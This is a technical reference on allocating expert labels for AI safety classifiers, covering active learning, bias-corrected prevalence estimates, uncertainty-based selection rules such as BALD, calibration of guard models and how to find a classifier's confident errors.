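Uncertainty sampling is a poor way to find rare harm because most cases near the classifier's boundary are harmless. *Exemplar Guided Active Learning* (2020) describes an extreme case in which an uncertainty-based method uses its whole budget without finding any examples of the rare class. Instead, a virologist can describe what a worrying request would look like, and the developer can search the traffic for similar ones. Each search takes longer than labelling a case, but it is worth the time when the class is rare enough.

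*Positive-First Most Ambiguous* (Zaher, Buisson and Joly, 2026) proposes a compromise for finding images of a rare category, such as an uncommon plant species. Its rule first selects images that the classifier rates as probably positive, starting with the least certain, and adds probable negatives only if the batch still has room. With one positive and five negative images to start and ten new labels a round, the rule found more varied examples and produced better classifiers than the standard methods did.

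The rule would suit a safety team with few labels, but it would miss harmful requests that the classifier scores low. A harmful request scored at 0.02 would have millions of others ahead of it in the queue, so no expert would see it. Some people also disguise harmful requests to get a low score, a problem that doesn't arise with plant photographs.

Developers who have few harmful examples shouldn't discard harmless ones just to balance the two classes. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) tested small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. With 1 to 10 positive examples, training on many negatives instead of an equal number raised recall on a set of spam emails by 9.3 percentage points. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was only 1.5 points. On text-message spam, which differed from the training data, the extra negatives reduced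 recall by 3.1 points with 1 to 10 positives and by 5.9 points with 50 to 150. A developer can get plenty of harmless examples from cheap labels on ordinary traffic, so experts need only label those that look dangerous.

### Why selected labels give the wrong average

Averaging the actively selected labels in the 2022 study would suggest that 40% of OpenAI's traffic was undesired, while the random labels give an estimate of 3.4%. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) points out that error rates measured on the model's least certain cases are inflated in the same way.

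They consider this bias far more harmful in testing than in training, where it can even be useful. A model that has overfitted, meaning that it has partly memorised its training data, underestimates its own error, while a training set full of hard cases pushes the estimate up. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) describes how these two effects can offset each other, so that correcting the selection bias doesn't improve the model. A developer can therefore usually train on selected labels as they are, but has to correct for the selection bias before using them to measure anything.

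The correction is called inverse-probability weighting. The developer records the probability πᵢ with which the procedure would select each case i, and divides by it:

estimated number of harmful cases = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

The sum runs over the labelled cases, and yᵢ is 1 for a harmful case and 0 for a harmless one. A case with a 1-in-100 chance of selection counts as 100 cases when it is selected and as zero otherwise, so on average it counts once.

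Suppose a classifier flags 100 out of 10,000 requests. The developer has experts label a random half of the flagged requests and a random hundredth of the others:

| | Requests | Labelled | Found harmful | Weight | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 50 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 9,900 | 99 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 149 | 21 | | 140 |

Without weights, 21 of the 149 labelled requests (14%) are harmful, and the classifier seems to have caught 20 of them, for a recall of 95%. With weights, 1.4% of the traffic is harmful and recall is 29% (40 out of 140).

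Each weighted count is correct on average, but recall is a ratio of counts and can be far off in a small sample. Here the estimate depends on the single harmful request that the experts found among the unflagged ones. If they had found none, the estimate would have been 100%, and if they had found two, 17%. Even if the true recall were 29%, about 37% of such samples would contain no unflagged harmful request, and the estimates across all samples would average about 51%.

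Weighting also requires every case to have some chance of selection. If a developer labels only the 2,000 cases with scores closest to 0.5, all the others have a selection probability of zero, and weighting cannot correct for their absence. The developer can instead draw cases at random, giving the more useful ones a higher probability while leaving every case some chance. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) gives versions of the estimator that work when the probabilities change after each label, as they usually do in active learning.

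Sampling more heavily from the cases a model is likely to get wrong can save many test labels. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used a language model to predict where another model would do badly, sampled those cases more heavily, and weighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Across several text classification tasks, including one on hate speech, this typically reduced the error of the performance estimate by 25% to 50% compared with random sampling. The method performed poorly in one setting, which they traced to many incorrect labels in the dataset. A wrong label distorts the estimate more when the case has a large weight.

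Even good sampling can't make up for a tiny label budget. When reviewers find nothing harmful among n random cases, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm is about 3/n, or more if they miss some harmful cases. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, similarly calculated that about 75 clean transcripts would rule out a flaw rate of 5% if human graders catch 80% of flaws. In the invented example at the start of this reference, the classifier missed 10 harmful requests among the 998,810 it did not flag, or 0.001%. Ruling out a higher miss rate than that, with reviewers who also catch 80% of harmful requests, would take about 375,000 clean labels, or 24 years of work at 300 a week.

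### Pinterest's daily sample

The image-sharing company Pinterest has found a way to measure rare violations every day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, estimate what share of all views went to content that broke a given policy. Each item j gets a sampling weight based on its number of views Cⱼ and its risk score sⱼ from an existing safety model:

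wⱼ = Cⱼ × (sⱼ + ε)

The small constant ε keeps the weight above zero even for an item with a very low score. An item with no score yet gets a typical one, such as the day's median, so new content stays in the sample. The probability pⱼ of drawing an item is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. With Yⱼ equal to 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimate adds up over the sampled items:

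prevalence = Σ(CⱼYⱼ / pⱼ) / Σ(Cⱼ / pⱼ)

The risk score affects which items get labels but is never used as a label. With the same number of labels, this sampling found 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violations in three policy areas as sampling by views alone. A chatbot developer could use the same method with Cⱼ set to 1 for every conversation.

Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violations, and drew samples of 10,000 to find out how strongly sampling should favour risky items. Multiplying the sampling weights by the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Using the score to the fourth power made 20% of the sample violations, but the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few items were weighted so heavily that they dominated every estimate. A sample that finds many violations can therefore give a very imprecise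 estimate of how common they are.

They also made the risk score less accurate, to imitate a model that had gone out of date. The estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the interval widened by 27% with moderate deterioration and 63% with severe deterioration. This is reassuring about ordinary drift. However, the original scores in the simulation separated violations from other content well, averaging 0.8 for violations and 0.2 for the rest. Harmful requests that score near zero would rarely be sampled, and each one that was would make the estimate jump.

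Pinterest can afford 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day in each policy area because a language model supplies them. Experts review its instructions, and the company checks its labels against human ones before launch and regularly afterwards. This matters because even a small rate of false positives is a serious problem when violations are rare. If the true prevalence is θ, and the labeller catches a share r of violations and wrongly marks a share f of harmless items, then:

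measured prevalence = rθ + f(1 − θ)

With θ = 0.1%, r = 90% and f = 0.1%, the measured prevalence is about 0.19%, nearly double the true rate, and about half of the apparent violations are harmless. If only 0.02% of requests are harmful and the labeller is the same, the measured prevalence is about 0.12%, and roughly 85% of the apparent violations are harmless. A developer who knows r and f can solve the equation for θ, but estimating a small f takes many expert labels on harmless items.

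When a widely viewed violation keeps appearing in the daily samples, Pinterest has experts decide whether it reflects an unclear policy, a new kind of threat or a labelling mistake. Pinterest then clarifies the policy, sends the threat to enforcement or uses the mistake to improve the labeller. This is a good use of scarce expertise because each diagnosis requires a different response.

### Splitting 1,000 labels

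Suppose a developer has 1,000 expert labels for each round, or a little over three weeks' work at 300 a week. Markov and colleagues changed the mixture of their streams over time but did not publish the proportions, so the split below is a judgement based on the arithmetic above. A developer should adjust it as results come in.

| Use | Cold start | Growing | Mature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding harmful cases by search and high score | 500 | 300 | 150 |
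| Borderline cases for training | 0 | 200 | 300 |
| Random stream | 150 | 150 | 200 |
| Held-out test set | 300 | 250 | 250 |
| Second labels on earlier cases | 50 | 100 | 100 |

**The test set** takes a quarter or more of the budget throughout because the precision of measured recall depends on how many harmful cases the set contains. A measured recall of 90% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points with 30 harmful cases and 6 points with 100, and unequal weights widen both margins. If a tenth of the test labels turn out to be harmful, it will take about four rounds to collect 100. The developer should draw the test cases with known probabilities, moderately favouring high scores as Pinterest does, and keep them out of training. Near-copies also need to stay together, either in the training data or in the test set. If one user sends forty versions of a request and they are split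 between the two, the classifier will look better than it is.

**The random stream** can be much more useful if a language model screens the requests before experts label them. Without screening, it seems like the least productive use of expert labels, since 150 random requests will contain an average of 0.03 harmful ones at a base rate of 0.02%. Suppose a language model reads 100,000 random requests, catches 90% of the 20 harmful ones and wrongly marks 0.1% of the rest. It will mark about 118 requests. Experts can check all of them and use the remaining 32 of the 150 labels on a random sample of the others. Screening would cost $200 at the TikTok study's price of 0.2 cents per comment, but conversations are longer than comments and would cost more.

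The developer ends up with about 18 confirmed harmful requests that the safety classifier played no part in choosing. If the classifier flagged only nine of them, it has a serious problem that reviewing its own high-score stream would never have revealed. However, the language model may miss the same disguised requests as the classifier, and 32 checks on unmarked traffic are far too few to find out. An outsider has little control over which requests a random draw picks, so the stream is also useful for detecting attacks on the selection process.

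**Second labels** help keep mistakes out of the test set, where they do the most harm. In each category, Markov and colleagues audited 10 items that labellers had marked as undesired and 10 that the classifier scored above 50%. A random sample would have included many harmless items, which would have inflated agreement. They also split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used each model to score the other half. When a model's prediction differed from the label, they flagged the item. They audited a sample of the flagged items and, if more than 30% of the sampled labels were wrong, relabelled every flagged item.

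Neyman allocation, a formula from survey statistics, gives each group a share of the labels proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. It works badly here because most of the labels would go to unflagged requests. In the million-request example, with 1,000 labels, about 121 would go to the 1,190 flagged requests and 879 to the others, and experts would have less than a 1% chance of finding even one harmful request among those 879. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) also object, in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, that the developer doesn't know the standard deviations until someone has labelled a lot of cases.

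An alternative is to divide cases into simple groups, give each group labels in proportion to its size, and favour risky cases within each group. On a breast cancer dataset with 50 labels, random sampling had 1.65 times the mean squared error of this method, while favouring risky cases without groups did slightly worse than random sampling. On a dataset of handwritten digits, however, favouring risky cases without groups worked better than using groups.

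### Dividing the labels between domains

The 1,000 labels also have to cover biology, self-harm and cybersecurity. A reasonable approach is to guarantee each domain 250 labels and give the other 250 to the one with the worst test results or the most recent policy change. Splitting the labels by traffic would give almost all of them to the domain with the most cases and might leave biology with only a handful, even though a single missed biology request could contribute to a catastrophe. Splitting them equally would ignore differences in the quality of the three classifiers.

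Experts are not interchangeable, so a developer can't move 100 labels from psychiatrists to virologists at short notice. Their time also differs in cost. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes a software library for this kind of evaluation, recommends setting the budget in money when the costs of automatic and expert labels are known. In the standard formula for a fixed total cost, a group's number of labels is inversely proportional to the square root of the price per label. If reading a self-harm conversation takes four times as long as reading a request for exploit code, self-harm should get half as many labels, other things being equal. Other things are rarely equal, but the formula gives a reason not to cut self-harm to a quarter as many labels just because each one takes four times as long.

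### From cold start to a mature classifier

At a cold start the developer has few or no labels, and the classifier's uncertainty is a poor guide to where experts would draw the line. *Active Learning on a Budget* (2022) found that typical examples are more useful when labels are few, and unusual ones when there are many. In the cold-start column, half the budget therefore goes to finding clear examples of each kind of harm, and none goes to borderline cases. Synthetic cases can help fill gaps at this stage. They need more care later, since Markov and colleagues found that adding a large amount of noisy synthetic data to a good training set made the classifier worse.

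The developer should build the test set before the first training run. Otherwise they will be tempted to build it from leftover cases, and they won't be able to tell whether the first few rounds made any difference.

Once the classifier recognises the obvious cases, finding another hundred of them adds little. The spam experiment suggests that this point may come at around 50 to 150 confirmed harmful examples in a domain, though biology is more varied than spam and may need many more. A more direct sign is that experts keep confirming the classifier's predictions in the high-score stream. Labels should then go to borderline cases, except those that need a clearer policy first.

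A mature classifier still needs its random stream because its remaining misses are mostly harmful requests with low scores, which the high-score and borderline streams won't include, and because people keep inventing new ways to ask. The developer may also have to return to an earlier column for part of the traffic. When the policy on toxins changes, for example, the biology classifier may be mature for viruses but at a cold start for toxins. A single split for the whole domain would then give the classifier too few clear examples to learn the new rule.

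## Scoring cases for selection

Suppose a developer has budgeted for 300 expert labels on borderline biology cases and has a pool of a million unlabelled requests. It needs a rule that scores every request, so that it can send the top 300 to the experts. The common rules all use the output of one or more classifiers, but they differ in what they measure, how much computing they need and which cases they get wrong.

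### Least confidence, margin and entropy

Lewis and Gale named uncertainty sampling in their 1994 paper *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, where they used it to classify newswire stories. Uncertainty sampling has three common versions. In the notation used here, P(y | x) is the classifier's probability that case x belongs to category y, and ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are the two most probable categories.

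- Least confidence picks the case with the largest 1 − P(ŷ₁ | x).
- Margin picks the case with the smallest P(ŷ₁ | x) − P(ŷ₂ | x).
- Entropy picks the case with the largest H = −Σ P(y | x) log₂ P(y | x), measured in bits.

With only two categories, such as harmful and harmless, all three pick the case whose score is closest to 0.5. They can pick different cases when there are more categories. The invented scores below use OpenAI's three categories of biological content.

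| | Low-risk dual use | High-risk dual use | Weaponization | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 1.12 bits |
| Request 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.57 bits |

The margin rule picks request 1, and the other two rules pick request 2. If the system blocks both high-risk dual use and weaponization, request 1 is a poor choice, because the classifier gives a 98% probability that it belongs in a blocked category. Request 2 could belong in either a blocked or an allowed category. A developer can avoid this problem by adding the probabilities of all categories that lead to the same action before applying any of the rules.

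These rules require very little extra computation, because a deployed system has already scored its traffic and the developer only has to sort the scores. Their main weakness is that they don't distinguish between kinds of doubt. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, point out that selecting by entropy can repeatedly pick cases where the labels themselves are noisy, such as questions on which experts disagree.

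### Committees and mutual information

In query by committee, the developer trains several classifiers on the same labelled data but makes them differ, for example by starting each from different random weights or giving each a different random sample of the labels. It then picks the cases on which they disagree most. A simple measure of disagreement is vote entropy. If V(y) of the C members vote for category y:

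vote entropy = −Σ (V(y)/C) log₂ (V(y)/C)

Counting votes throws away useful information. Suppose two members score a request at 0.49 and two at 0.51. The vote is tied, so vote entropy is at its maximum of 1 bit, although the members practically agree. A better measure compares each member's probabilities P_c with the committee's average P̄, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

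disagreement = (1/C) Σ_c Σ_y P_c(y | x) log₂ [P_c(y | x) / P̄(y | x)]

For the tied request this is only 0.0003 bits.

Houlsby and colleagues approached the problem from a different direction. They wanted the label that would most reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, θ, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Calculating this directly means updating the model for every candidate case and every possible label. However, a label carries as much information about the parameters as the parameters carry about the label, so they could turn the calculation around:

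I(y; θ | x) = H[average prediction] − average of H[each prediction]

This quantity is called mutual information, and they named the selection rule Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). In practice, a committee can stand in for the full range of plausible parameters, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains. The result then equals the Kullback–Leibler measure above, as *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) points out.

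The table applies the formula to three cases scored by a committee of four.

| Case | Members' scores | Mean score | Entropy of the mean | Mean of the entropies | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.05, 0.05, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |

For case B, a member that gives 0.05 has an entropy of −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 = 0.216 + 0.070 = 0.286 bits. A member that gives 0.95 has the same entropy, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.286 = 0.714 bits. Uncertainty sampling ranks A and B equally because both have a mean of 0.5, but BALD scores B much higher than A.

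To see why B may be useful to label for training, suppose the developer trusts each pair of members equally and an expert then labels the case harmful. By Bayes' rule, the developer's trust in the pair that gave 0.95 should rise from 50% to 95%. The committee's score for an identical request becomes 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Uncertainty about which pair is right falls from 1 bit to 0.286 bits, a difference of 0.714 bits again.

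A label for case A does not favour any member over the others, and all four would still give 0.5. They should also learn that score if experts had split evenly on similar cases, so case A suggests policy ambiguity. The developer will probably learn more by asking two experts for their reasons than by adding one more verdict to the training data.

A committee of four costs about four times as much to train and run as one classifier. A developer can save money by training four small final layers on top of one shared network, but the members will then make more of the same mistakes.

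### Why the separation is imperfect

Committee members usually start from the same language model and learn from the same labels, so they can all do badly on the same kinds of request. If their training data lacks a laboratory slang term, all four may give a score of 0.5 to a request that uses it. The request will then look like case A, even though any virologist could label it easily. A request with missing context, such as one for help with a penetration test that gives no evidence of permission, can also look like case A.

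The reverse mistake can also happen. Suppose two experts gave opposite labels to nearly identical requests. If each committee member trains on a random sample of the labels, some samples will include only the "harmful" label and others only the "harmless" one. A third similar request will then look like case B, and the developer will request another expert label on a question the policy does not settle.

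*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that BALD is an estimate that can be far off. In simulations simple enough to calculate exactly, it was a poor estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove, but a better estimate of how much the next label would reveal about the parameters. In active learning experiments, selecting cases by BALD still produced better classifiers than selecting them by entropy. A developer can therefore reasonably use BALD to rank cases for the next batch, but a score of zero doesn't prove that the policy is ambiguous.

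*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) reports a more serious problem, which is that existing estimates of model uncertainty become almost random when the labels are truly ambiguous. It uses a different formula, based on variance, that avoids some of the mathematical flaws of mutual information:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

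Here p is each member's score and p̄ is the average. The first term on the right measures ambiguity and the second measures disagreement. Case A gives 0.25 = 0.25 + 0, and case B gives 0.25 = 0.0475 + 0.2025. The two formulas agree on these cases, but neither can detect a blind spot that all the members share.

A developer can trust the separation if the classifier passes a further test that *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) calls higher-order calibration. Over a group of cases that the classifier treats alike, the ambiguity it predicts must match the real ambiguity on average. A developer can roughly check this with 40 labels, by having two experts independently judge each of 20 cases like A. If experts are evenly split on such cases, the two labels should differ on about ten of them. If the labels match on nearly all of them, the uncertainty came from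 the classifier, and the labels belong in the training set.

### Expected error reduction

A label is most useful if it helps the classifier with many other cases. Expected error reduction tries to measure this directly. For each candidate x, the developer adds it to the training data with each possible label y, retrains, and adds up the errors that the new classifier expects to make on the pool U:

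expected error = Σ_y P(y | x) Σ_u [1 − P₊(ŷ | u)]

P₊ is the retrained classifier's probability, and ŷ is its most probable category for case u. The rule picks the candidate with the smallest total. A request that resembles nothing else in the pool will rank low, even if its own score is 0.5.

Retraining the classifier once for each possible label of each request would take two million retrainings for a pool of a million requests with two possible labels. At one second each, that is 23 days, before counting the time to rescore the pool. A developer could instead shortlist 200 candidates with a faster rule, retrain only the classifier's last layer and add up the errors over a sample of the pool.

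Expected gradient length is a substitute that takes less computation and estimates how much a label would change the parameters. If the last layer turns a list of numbers z into a score p by logistic regression, the estimate is 2p(1 − p) times the Euclidean length of z. The first factor measures uncertainty. The second depends on the scale of z, so the developer has to scale z sensibly or the rule will favour some requests only because their numbers are larger.

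Expected error reduction also relies on the current classifier to estimate how likely each label is. If a harmful request scores 0.02, the rule gives only 2% weight to the possibility that the expert labels it harmful, even though the classifier would learn most from that label. The retrained classifier is then used to estimate its own errors, so a label that rightly made it less certain about a hundred other requests would raise the expected error and make the candidate less likely to be selected.

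### Choosing a batch without near-duplicates

Experts work in batches, and the top 300 cases may include forty versions of the same request. The extra copies add little information. In Case B, two copies scored separately have 0.71 bits each, or 1.43 in total, but scored together they have only 0.88 bits, because an expert's judgment on one nearly settles the other. The second copy therefore adds 0.17 bits, and even forty copies can't provide more than 1 bit, since the only open question is which pair of committee members is right. A batch version of BALD makes this calculation for every combination of cases, but *Batch Active Learning at Scale* (Citovsky, DeSalvo and colleagues) notes that it becomes infeasible for large batches.

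They propose a simpler method called Cluster-Margin. Applied to a batch of 300 requests, it would work as follows:

1. Convert every request into an embedding, a list of numbers taken from the classifier's second-to-last layer, and group requests with similar embeddings into clusters. This happens only once.
2. In each round, shortlist the requests with the smallest margins, perhaps 3,000 of them.
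3. Sort their clusters from smallest to largest.
4. Take one random request from each cluster in turn, then go back to the smallest cluster that still has any left, until there are 300.

Citovsky and colleagues compared Cluster-Margin with two other methods. CoreSet repeatedly picks the case farthest from those already chosen and ignores uncertainty. BADGE spreads its choices over gradients, which are larger for uncertain cases, so it accounts for both uncertainty and variety. Both repeat their search for variety in every round, which is slow for the batches of 100,000 to a million labels that Cluster-Margin was designed for, but speed matters much less for 300 expert labels.

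Clustering the whole pool can also be slow, so Citovsky and colleagues cluster only the initial labelled cases and assign the rest to those clusters. With live traffic, a new kind of request may be assigned to an old cluster and left out of the batch in favour of a familiar case, so a safety team should probably recluster whenever the traffic changes.

*Introducing GIST* (Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach, 2026) describes an algorithm that keeps a batch varied by setting a minimum distance between cases. The algorithm selects the most useful case, excludes every case within that distance of it, and repeats these steps with the remaining cases until the batch is full. It builds batches this way for many distances and keeps the one with the highest score, which combines usefulness and distance. A version called GIST-margin uses uncertainty as the measure of usefulness. Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach prove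 that GIST always reaches at least half of the best possible score, and that guaranteeing more than 56% is computationally intractable in general. The proof applies only to this score, so it doesn't guarantee an accurate classifier.

Methods like these depend on the quality of the embeddings. "Scan my server" and "scan their server" may be almost identical in an embedding but can fall on opposite sides of a cybersecurity policy. Such a pair shows precisely where the policy's boundary is, but a minimum distance would drop one of the two. Taking the smallest clusters first can send experts garbled text and pasted error messages, which are among the rarest requests in real traffic. A developer can limit both problems by reserving a few labels for contrasting pairs and filtering out unreadable text before clustering.

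### Calibration

All of these formulas treat scores as probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the cases it scores at 0.8 are harmful. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The developer groups N test cases into bins by the classifier's confidence in its verdict, compares confidence with accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

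ECE = Σ (cases in bin / N) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models, which are language models trained as safety classifiers, on 12 benchmarks. Several of the models gave most of their verdicts with confidence above 90%. WildGuard, the best calibrated model for user prompts, had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 14.4%, ranging from 4.4% to 33.8% across benchmarks. On prompts written to get around safeguards, WildGuard's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%. A classifier can therefore classify cases well and still give very misleading probabilities.

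Newer guard models have the same problem. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measured an average ECE of 13.84% for Qwen3Guard and 8.75% for their own model, which compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the text. When they revealed prompts a tenth at a time, many guard models jumped from a low score to near-certainty as soon as a suspicious phrase appeared. Moving the phrase "credit card details" within a prompt could also reverse the verdict. Such a model gives few requests middling scores, and some of those scores may be due to word order.

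Temperature scaling is the standard correction. The developer divides each score's log-odds, L(s) = ln[s / (1 − s)], by a constant T chosen on labelled cases. If T is 2, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.88. The order of the scores and which of them are closest to 0.5 stay the same, so uncertainty sampling with two categories will pick the same cases. Temperature scaling does change mutual information, and it makes scores from different classifiers easier to compare. For prompts, Liu, Huang and colleagues had more success with contextual calibration, which estimates a model's general bias towards one answer and removes it. This shifts all the scores, so it can change which cases are selected.

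### Recentring on the operating threshold

Labels for training should come mostly from cases that score near the operating threshold τ, where the system's behaviour changes. This threshold is seldom 0.5. If τ is 0.9, the system lets through a request that scores 0.5, and it will still let it through if a new label moves the score to 0.6.

Nor does a score of 0.5 usually mean an even chance of harm, because training sets contain far more harmful cases than real traffic does. A rough correction is:

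real odds = score odds × (odds of harm in traffic / odds of harm in training data)

If 40% of the training data is harmful but only 0.02% of traffic is, a case that scores 0.5 has about a 0.03% chance of being harmful, and one that scores 0.9 has about a 0.27% chance. The correction assumes that harmful and harmless cases in the training data resemble those in traffic. Active learning breaks this assumption by design, so the developer should check the corrected scores against the random stream.

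Uncertainty sampling can be recentred on the threshold by picking the cases with the smallest distance in log-odds, |L(s) − L(τ)|. The simplest measure, |s − τ|, works badly near the ends of the scale. With τ at 0.9, it puts a score of 0.99 slightly closer to the threshold than a score of 0.80, although in log-odds the 0.99 is 2.40 away and the 0.80 is only 0.81 away. A developer who doesn't trust the score values at all can use ranks, which stay the same under any distortion that keeps the scores in order. The threshold in the million-request example flagged 1,190 requests, so the experts could label a sample of those ranked between about 600 and 2,400.

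Committees need recentring too. Suppose the four members score a request at 0.85, 0.85, 0.95 and 0.95. At a threshold of 0.5, all four vote "harmful" and vote entropy is zero, but at a threshold of 0.9 the vote is tied. For BALD, the developer can subtract L(τ) from each member's log-odds and convert the results back to probabilities before applying the formula.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* gives a theoretical reason for moving the centre. It defines uncertainty as the loss to expect from the best available action. If p is the real chance of harm, blocking has an expected loss of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm, and answering has an expected loss of p times the cost of a miss. The smaller of the two is largest where they are equal:

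p* = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

This is 0.5 only when both errors are equally bad. If a miss is 99 times as bad, uncertainty is greatest at 1%.

Recentring has a drawback when the system has a wide safety margin, because experts will label almost everything near the threshold harmless. Experts should also label some cases with higher scores, where they start to hesitate, because those labels show how far the developer can safely narrow the margin.

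The score on which selection should be centred can also change when the developer updates the language model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines how these updates affect small classifiers that read the model's internal activity if the developer keeps the same threshold. It counts a classifier as damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubles or falls by at least half. After every update, the developer should rescore a fixed set of harmless cases and reset τ before choosing the next batch.

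Scores may not be comparable across products either. *UniGuard* (2026) tested a classifier that refers cases to a person or a stronger model when its confidence is low. A version without special calibration training did well on the cases it classified itself, but it would have referred most cases when the kind of input was unfamiliar. A single list ranked by uncertainty could therefore fill up with cases from whichever product has the worst-calibrated scores. Giving chat, coding agents and file uploads separate lists avoids this.

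### Uncertainty from language-model judges

A developer can also use a general language model as a judge by giving it the policy and a case and having it answer "safe" or "unsafe". There are several ways to get an uncertainty score from such a judge.

The cheapest uses token probabilities. Before the judge produces its verdict, it gives every possible next word a raw score z, and the developer compares the two that matter:

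P(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) / [e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe)]

This works much less well if the judge writes out its reasoning first. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, found that reasoning improved average accuracy but pushed scores towards 0 or 1, even for wrong answers. For one safe input, the predicted probability of being unsafe rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning. At a 1% false-positive rate, a fine-tuned safety classifier caught 40.0% of unsafe cases without reasoning and 13.8% with it. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a reasoning model with 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, which leaves uncertainty sampling almost no way to rank cases.

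Having the judge state its confidence in words is worse. Chegini and colleagues found that, at a 1% false-positive rate, stated confidence detected no positive cases on several datasets. Combining the token scores from a run with reasoning and a run without it gave them the advantages of both modes, and is probably the best default for selection too.

Another approach is to run the judge several times and count the verdicts. In the NVIDIA study *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) ran a reasoning guard model four times on each training example. The model was right all four times on 85% of the examples. They treated examples with two or three correct answers as close to the decision boundary and gave them extra weight in a second round of training, which improved performance by only 0.5%.

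Four runs give a coarse measure of the judge's consistency. If the judge answers "unsafe" half the time on a given case, all four verdicts will still agree 12.5% of the time. If it answers "unsafe" only 10% of the time, they will disagree 34% of the time. Sreedhar and colleagues also had labels, so they could count correct answers. In an unlabelled pool, agreement among the four verdicts doesn't show whether they are correct.

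Repeated runs may also fail to reveal ambiguity. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), which studies question answering, found that models tend to answer ambiguous questions under one interpretation, with apparent confidence. Uncertainty scores were lower for ambiguous questions than for questions the models got wrong. A judge could similarly treat a penetration test as authorised on every run, with no sign of uncertainty.

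*Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), a paper on medical questions, describes methods that generate several clarified versions of an input and measure how much the answers vary. A safety team could adapt this to a request about accessing a server by writing one version in which the user owns the server and one in which they do not. If the judge's verdict changes, the case depends on a missing fact, and an expert label on the original text will be of little use.

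The remaining option is to compare different judges. Models from different companies are less likely to share blind spots than four copies of one model, so their disagreement is a better sign of model uncertainty. However, some of the disagreement will come from differences in when each company's models refuse, even if every judge receives the same written policy. A judge that scores every case 0 or 1 will also seem to disagree strongly with one that gives less extreme scores, so the developer should convert scores to ranks or recalibrate them before comparing judges.

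### Confident errors

All four members gave Case C in the committee table a score of 0.02. Even if the case is harmful, none of these rules will select it, because its entropy is low, its mutual information is zero, and its score is far from any likely threshold.

Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, shows that more labels may never correct such an error. In safety terms, his example places requests on a line from harmless-looking to harmful-looking, in four groups:

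| Position on the line | Share of cases | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Far left | 45% | Harmless |
| Centre left | 5% | Harmful |
| Centre right | 5% | Left half harmless, right half harmful |
| Far right | 45% | Harmful |

The classifier is a single cut-off that counts everything to its right as harmful. The first random labels probably all come from the two large groups, which puts the cut-off in the centre-right group. Every later query is for the case nearest the cut-off, so it also comes from the centre-right group. The classifier ends up with an error of 5% because it wrongly counts the whole centre-left group as harmless, and no case from that group is ever queried. A cut-off just to the left of that group would have an error of 2.5%.

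Dasgupta's remedy is to keep every cut-off that fits the labels so far, not only the best one. These cut-offs cover the whole gap between the two large groups, so some classify the centre-left group differently, and the learner selects a case there for labelling. This is hard to copy with neural networks. A committee of four is a tiny sample of the classifiers that would fit the labels, and its members tend to be alike. Keeping every classifier that fits would hardly narrow the search, because a large network can fit almost any set of labels.

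To find the classifier's confident errors, a developer needs evidence from another source, such as a language-model judge from a different family. The developer runs the judge over the pool and ranks requests by L(judge) − L(classifier), which puts requests that only the judge scores as dangerous at the top. Many of the top cases will be the judge's mistakes, but an expert can dismiss most of these quickly.

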